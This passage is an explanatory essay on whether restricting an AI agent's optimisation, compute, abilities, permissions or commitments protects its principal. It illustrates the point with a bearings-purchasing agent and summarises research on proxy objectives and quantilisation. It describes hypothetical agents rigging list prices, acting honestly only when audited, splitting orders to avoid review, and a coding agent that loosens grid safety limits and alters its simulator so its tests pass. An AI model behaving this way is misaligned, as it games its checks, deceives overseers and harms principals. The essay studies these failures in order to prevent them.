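# Can restricting an AI agent's reasoning, abilities or commitments protect the person it acts for?

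## Principals, agents and five ways to restrict an agent

When someone delegates a task, economists call the person or organisation the work is done for the principal, and whoever chooses the actions the agent. The agent may be a broker, a company manager or, increasingly, an AI system. Problems arise when the two have different goals. One remedy is to change the agent's goals. If nobody knows how to do that, or how to check that it has worked, a cruder remedy is to make the agent weaker: have it search less hard for the best result, give it a smaller computer, leave out some of its skills, forbid some of its actions, or deny it the power to make binding promises and threats. Such restrictions limit the harm an agent can do, which is why few firms let a new clerk sign cheques. They also limit the good it can do, so the difficulty is to reduce the harm without losing too much of the benefit.

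### A purchasing agent with a slightly wrong goal

A firm that makes pumps, for example, needs a steady supply of bearings. Its production manager used to buy them herself, in a hurry, at the supplier's list price of $10. The firm now lets an AI agent negotiate with suppliers and place the orders. It has to give the agent a numerical target and picks recorded savings, which are the supplier's list price minus the price the firm pays, added up over all orders. The firm wants good bearings, on time, at low cost. Recorded savings are a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the principal wants, and usually a decent one. When the agent talks a supplier down from $10 to $8, the ledger shows a saving of $2, and the firm is $2 better off.

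Now suppose a supplier will raise its list price to $14 and then discount it to $9. The ledger shows a $5 discount. Compared with the honest deal, the supplier earns a dollar more per bearing, the firm pays a dollar more, and the agent's score more than doubles.

That dollar is the cost of misalignment, meaning any difference between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants. When a single number captures the difference, it is usually called bias. In a 2014 essay for the IEET, an ethics institute, the legal philosopher John Danaher says the principal–agent problem arises because the parties' interests may diverge and the agent has information the principal lacks. His example is someone who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer can't tell how many houses the agent viewed or how hard he bargained, and the agent wants his fee and won't have to live there. The pump-maker is in the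 same position, because its ledger shows a $5 discount but not that the supplier raised the list price that morning.

None of this requires ill will. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a poorly or incompletely defined objective as a standard case of misaligned AI, and equates it with the principal–agent problem of economics, law and political science. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. It predicts that this will change once agents act for many different people, firms and other agents whose objectives nobody else knows. The purchasing agent has no hidden agenda either, since it maximises exactly what the firm told it to maximise.

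Capability is how well an agent can achieve whatever it pursues, whether or not the principal wants it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, starts from the premise that alignment and capability can occur in any combination. It defines two players as perfectly aligned if and only if they have identical preferences. Maximal capability guarantees the best outcome for the agents, but guaranteeing the best outcome for the principals also requires full alignment. The independence of alignment and capability matters because most restrictions change an agent's capability or available actions without reducing its misalignment, so a restricted purchasing agent still ranks $5 above $2.

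The firm may also be right to keep its flawed agent, since it now pays $9 a bearing and its manager used to pay $10. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a capable agent faces different decisions from those its principal would face alone, so she has to compare the results she expects on her own problems with those she expects from the agent on its problems. A somewhat misaligned agent can be the better choice if its reach gives access to better problems, and an agent whose judgement she values may not be worth using if its reach leads it into worse ones. The manager had time for one phone call, while the agent can haggle with two hundred suppliers in an afternoon. Restricting it to five would lose the firm some of the benefit of that reach on every order.

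### Errors, reward hacking and strategic behaviour

The agent may misread a quote and pay $9.80 when it could have paid $8. This is an incompetent error, which lowers the agent's score as well as hurting the firm. A more capable agent would make it less often.

In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent scores well on the proxy objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Each discounted bearing adds to the purchasing agent's score, so the agent may learn by trial and error to keep ordering bearings, needed or not, and fill the warehouse. It can learn this without any idea of what anyone thinks or will do. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to race a boat and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat drove in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

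Behaviour is strategic when an agent chooses it because of how it expects others, including the principal, to respond. The rigged discount is strategic if the agent proposes it, since the agent has to foresee that the supplier will agree and that the firm won't notice. Other examples are splitting a large order into small ones that the manager won't bother to review, and dealing honestly in the months when the auditors visit.

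Planned misbehaviour requires a lot of an agent. In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what an AI system needs before it goes "rogue", his term for seeking or keeping power in problematic and unintended ways. Plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must understand its situation well enough to see the opportunity. It must care at least a little about the consequences of its actions, over a period long enough for the plan to work. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to break into other machines for extra computing power, however useful that would be. The agent must also judge the misbehaviour to be better than the best honest alternative. Rigging a list price is much less serious than a grab for power, but it requires the same things to a lesser degree. Carlsmith observes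 that each condition is a possible point of intervention, and that applies to price rigging too.

Designers restrict agents to prevent reward hacking and strategic behaviour. Most restrictions don't reduce incompetent error, and some increase it, because an agent with less time or knowledge will misread more quotes. A spending cap is a partial exception, since it limits the loss on any single order, whether the agent placed it dishonestly or by mistake. Restrictions that prevent strategic behaviour also don't always prevent reward hacking. If the firm removed everything the agent knows about auditors, the agent could still fill a warehouse with unwanted bearings, because it never had to think about auditors to do so.

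### The five restrictions

From here on, "restriction" means a deliberate limit on an agent's optimisation, computing power, abilities, permitted actions or commitments. These five kinds of limit work differently, though people often group them together as "making the agent weaker".

*Weaker optimisation* means designing the agent to stop short of the highest-scoring action it can find, which an ordinary optimiser would take. The firm might have the purchasing agent accept the first deal that records a saving of $1.50, or limit how far it departs from the way the firm's human buyers used to order. The buyers' habits are then the base policy, the ordinary and presumably safe behaviour, and optimisation pressure is how far the agent departs from it. The agent may be able to get $5 but doesn't try to.

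*Less computing power.* The agent still takes the best option it finds, but it finds fewer. For example, the firm might let it compare only twenty quotes per order or plan only two moves ahead in a negotiation. This differs from weaker optimisation when the rigged deal is easy to find. An agent with little computing power that still seeks the largest savings takes the rigged deal as soon as it finds one, whereas an agent that settles for the first $1.50 may stop searching long before then, however much computing power it has.

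*Missing abilities or knowledge.* The firm removes a specific ability or piece of knowledge and leaves the rest, such as the agent's ability to calculate freight costs, unchanged. It might keep the audit calendar out of the agent's data, or choose a system that is poor at predicting how a sales team will respond to an offer.

A *permission limit* restricts which actions an agent may take. Examples are a cap of $5,000 per order, a list of approved suppliers, and no access to the ledger's list-price field. The agent may know exactly what it would do with a bigger budget, but the payment system rejects any order above the cap.

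*No commitments.* To commit is to bind oneself now to a later action, even one that will then be against one's interest. Suppose the agent tells a supplier that the firm will never buy from it again unless the price drops to $7 by Friday. The supplier knows that on Saturday the firm would still do best to buy at $8, so it has little reason to believe the threat. A contract that makes the firm pay a penalty if it comes back would make the threat credible, but an agent under this restriction can't use such a contract or a similar device. It also can't guarantee a year's orders in exchange for a lower price, which the firm might have wanted.

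### What a system can do and what it wants

The AI literature takes its standard vocabulary for these problems from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom separates two principal–agent problems. In the first, the sponsors of an AI project have to get human engineers to serve their interests, which is ordinary management. In the second, which he calls the control problem, the engineers have to get the AI to serve their interests. He divides solutions to the control problem into capability control and motivation selection. According to EA Forum's *Capability control method*, capability control restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection tries to restrict what it wants to do.

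Bostrom's capability control is a wider category than restriction. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists four methods: boxing (minimising contact between the system and the outside world), incentive methods (arranging the environment so that the system benefits from cooperating), stunting (limiting the system's faculties or information) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown if the system crosses a set limit). Incentives and tripwires take no ability away from an agent that behaves well, so they fall outside the five restrictions. Boxing overlaps with the permission limit. Stunting covers two more, and Danaher's IEET essay gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples of it. Weaker optimisation and the ban on commitments don't clearly fit any of the four methods.

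Bostrom thought stunting posed a dilemma, because a system stunted too much is just more dumb software, while one stunted too little overcomes its handicap. Withholding data may not work either, since a system can infer facts about many other subjects from even a narrow dataset (his example is peptide chemistry). A purchasing agent that has never seen the audit calendar could work it out from the dates when approvals slow down. Bostrom had a superintelligence in mind. With a system that buys bearings, the danger of stunting too little is surely smaller, but the danger of making it useless is no smaller. *Superintelligence 13* adds that capability control may only stall a system, letting a less careful developer's unrestricted one overtake it. It also says this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system could be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owner's goals.

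Carlsmith makes a slightly different distinction, between motivation control, which shapes what an AI agent wants, and option control, which shapes the options it has. He considers an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how she feels about theft, how likely she is to succeed, what happens if she fails, and how content she is with honest work. A company can act on several of these at once, just as people both make crime difficult and teach their children that it is wrong. Carlsmith complains that writers on AI alignment dwell on the extremes, either a system that is safe with any amount of power or a set of controls that would work against any motives.

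Carlsmith writes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (September 2025) that an agent's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. Less computing power and missing knowledge reduce the agent's capability, while permission limits and the ban on commitments mostly change its environment, since the payment system and contract law make the restricted actions possible. Weaker optimisation is harder to classify. The rigged deal is still open to the agent and within its abilities, so the restriction changes how the agent chooses, which looks more like a change of motive. Carlsmith acknowledges that many capability restrictions are ruled out for a superintelligence, which is by definition vastly better than humans at every cognitive task. He thinks option control has most to offer with earlier and weaker systems, such as the purchasing agent.

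### Telling protection from mere weakness

Carlsmith describes restricting a harmful option by eliminating it or by making it less likely to succeed. A restriction may instead only lower the agent's overall performance, which is easy to mistake for either of these. The bearings example shows how the three results differ. Without any restriction, the agent takes the rigged deal every time and the firm pays $9.

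Suppose the firm fixes all list prices at last January's catalogue and gives the agent no way to change them. The rigged deal at $9 is now recorded as saving $1, and the honest one is still recorded as saving $2. The agent picks the honest deal, though its reasoning is no better than before, and the firm pays $8. The restriction has removed the harmful option without preventing any useful work.

Suppose instead that the firm removes the agent's knowledge of which suppliers would accept a rigged price. If a supplier takes offence and breaks off the talks, no saving is recorded and the manager has to buy that batch herself at $10. If a crooked proposal succeeds with probability *p*, the agent expects a recorded saving of 5*p* dollars from trying it and 2 dollars from dealing honestly. When *p* is below 0.4, it deals honestly and the firm pays $8, although rigged deals are still possible. When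 *p* is 0.5, it expects a recorded saving of $2.50 from a crooked proposal, so it keeps trying. Half the orders are then rigged at $9 and the other half cost $10, so the firm's average price rises from $9 to $9.50 even though half as many orders are rigged.

Giving the agent a slower computer can produce the same figures. If the agent gets through only half the orders and rigs all of them at $9, while the manager handles the rest at $10, the average is again $9.50 and the number of rigged orders is again halved. Judged by that number alone, the restriction would look like a success. A fair test therefore has to measure both how often the agent does the harmful thing when it has the chance and what the principal ends up with overall.

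Slowing the agent down uniformly would have helped only if the unrestricted agent had been worse than having no agent. At $9, the purchasing agent is not worse than having no agent. But a list price of $17 and a price paid of $12 also give a recorded saving of $5, and the agent's goal gives it no reason to prefer one deal to the other.

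## Why a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal can do worse than a weak one

Once the pump-maker fixes list prices at last January's catalogue, the rigged discounts stop and every recorded saving is real. But the ledger still has no column for bearing quality. A supplier who won't go below $8 for good steel may accept $6 for bad steel. Only a good negotiator would get that offer, and it would do so every week and accept every time.

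The usual argument for keeping a misaligned agent weak generalises from cases like this:

1. The objective leaves out something the principal values.
2. A more capable agent can bring about more outcomes, including extreme ones.
3. The outcomes that score highest on the objective tend to sacrifice whatever it leaves out.
4. So beyond some point, making the agent more capable makes the principal worse off.

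Hardly anyone disputes that objectives leave things out. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives everyday examples from AI training, such as user ratings that stand in for helpful conversation and unit tests for working code. Objectives can also include too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. They construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture makes an optimiser perform badly when judged only by what people want for its own sake. Recorded savings have this flaw too, because the firm cares about discounts only because they usually make good bearings cheaper.

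A more capable agent can reach more outcomes, almost by definition. The contentious claim is that high-scoring outcomes tend to sacrifice what the objective omits, and most of the mathematics concerns when that is true.

### Two goods, one of them measured

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so the principal can't have a lot of everything. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The agent's objective counts only some of the attributes. Guided only by this objective, the agent gradually moves the world towards the highest score it can reach.

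One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the designers measure, value rises at first, then levels off and falls until the users' losses outweigh the early gains.

An example with two attributes shows why. Suppose the firm scores savings and quality in points, and its value is the sum of the two scores. The squares of the scores again add up to at most 100, because suppliers will make only limited concessions in total. The ledger measures only savings. The production manager used to insist on excellent bearings and paid a lot for them, so the agent starts from 2.8 points of savings and 9.6 of quality.

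| Savings (measured) | Quality (unmeasured) | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the agent helps the firm, because the manager was buying better bearings than the pumps needed. An agent too weak to get past 7 points of savings would look like an excellent purchase. An agent that reaches 9.6 has undone all of that benefit, and the last 0.4 points of savings lower quality by 2.8 points. Anyone who reads only the ledger sees steady improvement throughout.

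The reason the agent ends in the bottom row doesn't depend on these numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles anywhere, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum. If some quality were left, the agent could raise its score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to increase savings, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

### When the agent leaves the principal worse off

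Driving an attribute to its floor isn't always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and give at least that much utility is compact.) This roughly requires diminishing returns, meaning that the value added by each further unit of a good, relative to the resources it uses, falls towards zero. The second condition is that some unmeasured attribute has a sufficiently low floor. When both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete objective eventually takes the principal's utility below any given level, provided the floor is low enough for that level.

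The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks the theorem's result depends too heavily on the floor. He takes two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, limited by 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Neither can fall below zero, and only happiness is measured. The agent ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would let it fall that far for an extra 0.07 of happiness, and the total would be about −5.7. So the theorem guarantees very large harm only where things can get very bad. With bearings, the worst case might be a crate of scrap that the firm sends back or a seized pump in a hospital.

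Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though an agent can do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmeasured good is currently above its minimum and that every attainable state with that good at its minimum is worse than the current state. The firm in the table meets this condition, since it starts at 12.4 and can reach at most 10 with no quality. The condition fails for a firm whose manager buys so badly that it starts with 3 points of savings and 4 of quality. The agent also drives that firm's quality to zero, but raises its value from 7 to 10. Whether a capable agent with an incomplete goal is worse than no agent therefore depends on how well the principal was doing without it. Neth adds that all these results describe only where the agent ends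 up, not how long it takes to get there.

An agent can serve its principal badly even if its objective includes everything the principal values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study agents that care about every attribute the principal cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. They prove that for any point on the frontier, where more of one good means less of another, some objective that values every good is maximized there. One such objective leads the agent to serve as many meals as it can and give up on satisfaction altogether.

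This result is about which objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce the bad ones. In the pump-maker's case, a fairly large error in the weight given to quality does little harm, and far less than leaving quality out altogether. An agent that counts quality at a third of its true worth settles at about 9.5 points of savings and 3.2 of quality. The firm's value is then 12.6, well short of the best possible 14.14 but slightly above where it started.

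If the agent's objective is close enough to the principal's true values, she is guaranteed not to lose much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers an objective that scores every policy, meaning every way the agent could behave, within ε of its true value to the principal. The policy with the highest score is then worth at most 2ε less to her than the policy she would like best. This is because her favourite policy scores at most ε below its true value, the agent's chosen policy scores at least as high, and the chosen policy's true value is at most ε below its score.

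The difficulty is that ε has to cover every case, including those nobody has checked. On the manager's old orders, recorded savings matched real savings to the cent, because nobody had a reason to inflate list prices. On the $12 deal with the $17 list price, the recorded saving of $5 is really a loss of $2 against the manager's old price, an error of $7. A firm that checked the ledger against a thousand old orders would have concluded that ε was zero, but an optimiser searches for policies unlike the ones anybody checked.

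### Catastrophe as doing worse than an ignorant agent

The firm can add a column for quality, just as it fixed the list prices. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that a designer can usually patch any failure once she has seen it. They ask how much she would have to put into the objective beforehand to make a very capable agent safe.

In their model, the designer has a true reward function, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. She can't write it down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy. The agent knows how likely each of its policies is to lead to each outcome, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both reward functions are consequentialist, which here means they score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them.

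Marklund and colleagues call a policy uninformed if it contains no information about either the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They use the term *contemporary value* for the best expected value that any uninformed policy can achieve, because they think of it as the designer's position before she deploys any AI.

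An uninformed reward function also contains no such information, but the agent that maximises it knows the environment perfectly. The robot now gets up and skilfully rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The highest expected value the designer can get this way is the *primordial value*. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. A result is catastrophic if the designer's expected value falls below a safety threshold set between the primordial and contemporary values.

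They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is now at serious risk of a blackout. An agent acting at random would struggle to write any change the utility would accept.

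### The information a safe objective must carry

Theorem 1 of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound on the information that the proxy must carry about the designer's true preferences if the result is to stay above the safety threshold. In simplified notation:

*I* ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*(*t* ‖ *m* + *s*/2)

*I* is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, and the designer can't convey the proxy in fewer than *I* bits. The threshold is *t*, the primordial value is *m*, and *s* is the standard deviation of what the designer gets when the agent maximises an uninformed reward. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in, and *a* is the highest attainability of any outcome. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins is *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p*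 log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). Here it measures the information needed to raise the chance of a good result from *q* to *p*.

A toy case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose there is an infinite list of outcomes, each independently safe (worth 1) with probability 0.001 and otherwise unsafe (worth 0). A policy picked at random leads to a safe outcome with probability 0.9, so the contemporary value is 0.9. An agent that maximises an arbitrary reward in effect picks a random attainable outcome, so the primordial value is 0.001. Let the safety threshold be 0.5.

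The agent can bring about only one outcome in a million. In the model, each outcome gets a random label from one to a million, and then one label is drawn. The attainable outcomes are those with the drawn label.

The designer has to write the proxy, which ranks all the outcomes, before anyone draws the label. The agent then learns the label and brings about the highest-ranked outcome that carries it. The designer is safe only if that outcome is safe. Because she doesn't know which label will be drawn, she has to plan for all million of them, raising the average chance that each label's top outcome is safe from one in a thousand to one in two.

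For a single label this takes *D*(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or about 4 bits. Outcomes are independent, so what she conveys about one label doesn't help with the others, and the bits add up. Concentrating on some labels doesn't reduce the total. For example, making half of them perfectly safe and ignoring the rest would take about 5 bits per label on average. The proxy therefore has to contain at least 4 million bits of information about what she wants.

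The divergence reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome, and 1/*a* reflects how many the designer has to pick out because most turn out to be unattainable. The second factor matters far more. Each label would take 9 bits instead of 4 if safe outcomes were a thousand times rarer, whereas the total number of bits would be a thousand times larger if attainable outcomes were that much rarer.

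Four million bits is half a megabyte, about the length of a novel, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of them. The terabytes look like an overestimate. Writing out one particular future in full may take that much, but the theorem counts only the bits needed to reach some safe future, and there may be a great many of those. The argument that the objective would have to be impossibly large rests mostly on attainability.

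### Does the bound apply to real preferences and real agents?

The toy designer needs a million plans because she knows nothing about which outcomes are attainable. If someone told her the winning label in advance, 4 bits would be enough. The theorem makes the same assumption by requiring that the proxy contain no information about the environment beyond what follows from the designer's preferences. That is reasonable when the agent is a superintelligence that discovers possibilities nobody had thought of, but less so when the designer is a production manager who has bought bearings for twenty years and has a fair idea of what suppliers can do.

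The assumption that outcomes have independent values is harder to defend. It means that learning how much the designer likes one outcome gives no clue about any other. But a firm that dislikes cracked bearings on Monday also dislikes them on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and offer Theorem 2 as a partial answer. It assumes that outcomes fall into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and different groups have independent values. The bound keeps its form, except that *a* becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. An agent may find it much easier to reach some outcome in a group than any particular one, so the bound can shrink.

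Marklund and colleagues doubt that it shrinks much. If chance plays no part in the environment, and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. They call this assumption extreme, and it seems wrong for bearings. In the group "sound bearings, on time, for under $9", any exact sequence of orders, invoices and delivery notes is almost certainly unattainable, but the agent can nearly always achieve one of them. The group's attainability is then close to 1, and the multiplier disappears. The theorem therefore no longer shows that a safe objective is hard to write, though it could still be hard, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

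How far real preferences generalise is partly an empirical question. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training a system on several proxies, each with its own data and standard of acceptable performance, and then testing it on proxies it has never seen. For example, the pump-maker could train its agent on savings and delivery times, then test it on how often customers return pumps. If good results on some proxies reliably carried over to others, the designer would need to specify far less than independence implies.

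Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent knows its environment completely. A purchasing agent that has to guess what its suppliers will accept is somewhere between such an agent and the robot on the floor. Theorem 1 doesn't cover that range, though Theorem 3 of the same paper shows that an agent held close enough to uninformed behaviour can beat the contemporary value.

The agent must also pursue the proxy once it is deployed. Developers often train a system on a reward, then deploy it with its parameters frozen, at which point it isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system behaves as if it were. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* treats consequentialist planning as a basic assumption of two well-known takeover stories and finds the arguments for it unconvincing. That scepticism is compatible with the theorem. Marklund and colleagues claim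 that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but a dangerous objective does harm only if an agent pursues it.

### Asking the principal along the way

In Theorem 1, the designer has to convey everything before the agent starts work. Suppose she can also answer questions afterwards. Once the toy agent knows the winning label, it can describe attainable outcomes one at a time and ask whether each is safe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, it needs about a thousand yes-or-no answers on average, compared with 4 million bits in advance. Marklund and colleagues regard learning preferences during operation as a promising way to reduce risk without weakening the agent, although they haven't worked out when it succeeds. Asking works only if the designer can recognise a safe outcome from its description and the agent describes it honestly. An agent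 that still maximises a fixed proxy may have no reason to ask.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version in which the principal replaces the objective at regular intervals. At each check she measures the goods with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the value of a little more of a good divided by how much of the resource limit it uses. In the table, the sensitivity of a good at level *x* is 1/(2*x*). At the start this is 0.18 for savings and 0.05 for quality, so the firm is right to reward savings. The sensitivities become equal when both goods reach 7.07, and the firm should stop the agent at that point.

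They can guarantee improvement only if the agent is efficient, meaning that it never gives up an unmeasured good without gaining more of a measured one. If the agent might ruin quality for a negligible gain in savings, it is safest to switch it off before it does anything. The agent must also work slowly relative to the time between checks. A weekly review comes too late if the agent can get from the top row of the table to the bottom in one afternoon.

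Neth points out that the firm can't calculate sensitivities without measuring quality, and people use proxies because things like quality are hard to measure. He suggests a less demanding rule, which is to watch whether things are getting better or worse overall and stop the agent when they get worse. Even this can fail, because the damage may show up late. For example, cheap bearings might run well for a year before failing.

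Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that leaves every unmeasured good unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain for the principal. The benefit depends on how much slack there is. The badly run firm, with 3 points of savings and 4 of quality, could raise its savings to 9.2 without changing quality, for a value of 13.2. The firm in the table has no slack, so its agent could make no gain. In both cases, someone has to make the agent preserve things that nobody has listed.

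### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Theorem 1 covers only objectives that score outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with deontological objectives, which score the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. If an agent is rewarded for asking three suppliers for quotes, having a sample tested and taking the cheapest offer that passes, it has no incentive to find the man with the bad steel.

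The manager can write that procedure because she knows how to buy bearings, but nobody can write one for curing cancer. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do. A designer who rewards the outcome can ask for a cure without knowing how to find one. Judging actions instead gives up much of that advantage, and sometimes ordinary improvements too. An agent trained to buy exactly as the manager did would never have bought the bad steel, but it would still be paying $10.

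## Making the agent optimise less hard

With weaker optimisation, the firm keeps recorded savings as the agent's goal but changes how the agent chooses, aiming to do better than either copying the manager or maximising those savings would. The agent might accept any option that is good enough, pick at random from the better actions the manager might have taken, or be penalised for departing from her habits.

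### Accepting anything above a threshold

A satisficing agent accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold, such as a recorded saving of $1.50 per bearing. An honest discount from $10 to $8 meets this threshold, but so does the deal with the $17 list price, which records a saving of $5 while losing the firm $2. The rule sets no maximum, so even an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option complies with it.

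The firm's protection therefore depends on how the agent picks among the options that pass. If the agent takes the first one it finds, the firm is relying on the search to reach an honest option before a dishonest one. If it picks at random, the firm is relying on most of the options being honest, but there may be one honest way to save $2 and hundreds of ways to inflate a list price. An agent that tries to be as sure as possible of reaching $1.50 is a maximiser again, since it maximises the probability of success, and inflating a list price may be more reliable than haggling. A ceiling of $2.50 doesn't solve the problem either, because a supplier can raise the list price to $12 and then charge $10, which produces a recorded saving of $2 when the firm has saved nothing.

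### Sampling from the best of ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor's alternative, quantilisation, uses the base policy to determine which options the agent can choose from. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that is given the task of making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts with a probability for every action under the base policy. For the pump-maker, the actions are the orders the manager might plausibly have placed. The agent ranks them by recorded savings, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. If *q* is 1, it imitates the manager. As *q* approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring order she might have placed. The number of ways to inflate a list price no longer matters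 much, because even hundreds of them together start with only the small probability that she would have used one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can guarantee that any particular apple is good.

The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base policy, and let *c*(*a*) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantiliser discards everything outside the best fraction *q* and scales up what is left to fill the gap, so it chooses *a* with probability *Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

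Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. This bound holds without anyone specifying the harm, so it covers harms the firm has never thought of.

Taylor also proved that no rule does better on these terms. If a rule makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, the bound fails when all the harm lies in that action. Among the rules that stay within this limit, quantilisation has the highest expected score, because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the highest-scoring actions. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of the work. Quantilisation suits a designer who can easily specify a safe policy but can say almost nothing about the harms.

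Suppose one in a million of the manager's orders would have led to a disaster, such as a seized pump in a hospital. With *q* = 0.01, the agent's risk is at most a hundred times higher, or one in ten thousand per order. It gets that high only if every disastrous order is among the best 1% by recorded savings. If savings were unrelated to disasters, the risk would stay at one in a million. But bad steel is cheap, so disastrous orders tend to record high savings, and the firm should expect a risk close to one in ten thousand.

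### Ten thousand orders later

A risk of one in ten thousand may be acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 orders it means one expected disaster and, if the orders are independent, a 63% chance of at least one. The manager's own risk over the same number of orders was about 1%. If the firm will accept a total risk of 2%, *q* has to be 0.5, so the agent can only choose from the better half of her orders.

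Quantilising protects less well against harms that build up over several decisions. Suppose the manager used to dispute one invoice in a hundred, at random, and a small supplier will go bankrupt if the firm disputes its invoices three weeks running. When she made the decisions, the chance of this in any given three weeks was one in a million. Disputing an invoice records a large saving, so it falls in the best 1%, and a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 does it every week. The supplier is then certain to go bankrupt in week three. Each decision stayed within the limit of a hundred times the base probability, but over three decisions the probability of bankruptcy rose by a factor of a hundred cubed, which is a million.

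If the firm applied the rule to whole three-week plans instead, the ruinous plan would have a probability of at most one in ten thousand. But the longer the plan, the less the agent can improve on the manager on each order. If savings on an order follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1, the best 1% of single orders save an average of $2.67 more than the average order. The best 1% of plans for 10,000 independent orders save less than 3 cents more per order, because good and bad orders within a plan mostly cancel out.

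### Is ordinary behaviour safe enough?

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted base policies would come from. The manager's records are an obvious source, but they can't establish a disaster rate as low as one in a million. A thousand orders without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a thousand. Multiplying that upper bound by a hundred gives about 30% per order.

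Records can also mislead if the manager did unmeasured good as well as unmeasured harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the score and an unmeasured remainder. It assumes that the remainder is never positive, so the score never underestimates true performance. If the remainder also averages at least −*k* under the base policy, a quantiliser's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*, which is another form of Taylor's bound.

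Suppose 1% of the manager's orders went to an expensive supplier who could deliver in an emergency, and keeping him in business was worth $50 an order to the firm. Another 1% were cheap orders of bad steel that cost the firm $50 each in repairs. The ledger recorded neither amount. The two cancel out, so the remainder averages zero and her buying looks harmless. With *q* = 0.1, the agent drops the expensive supplier and keeps all the bad steel, which now makes up 10% of its orders. The firm then loses an average of $5 per order that the ledger doesn't show.

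Carey proves that if the remainder can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantiliser in between.

### Paying for distance from the base policy

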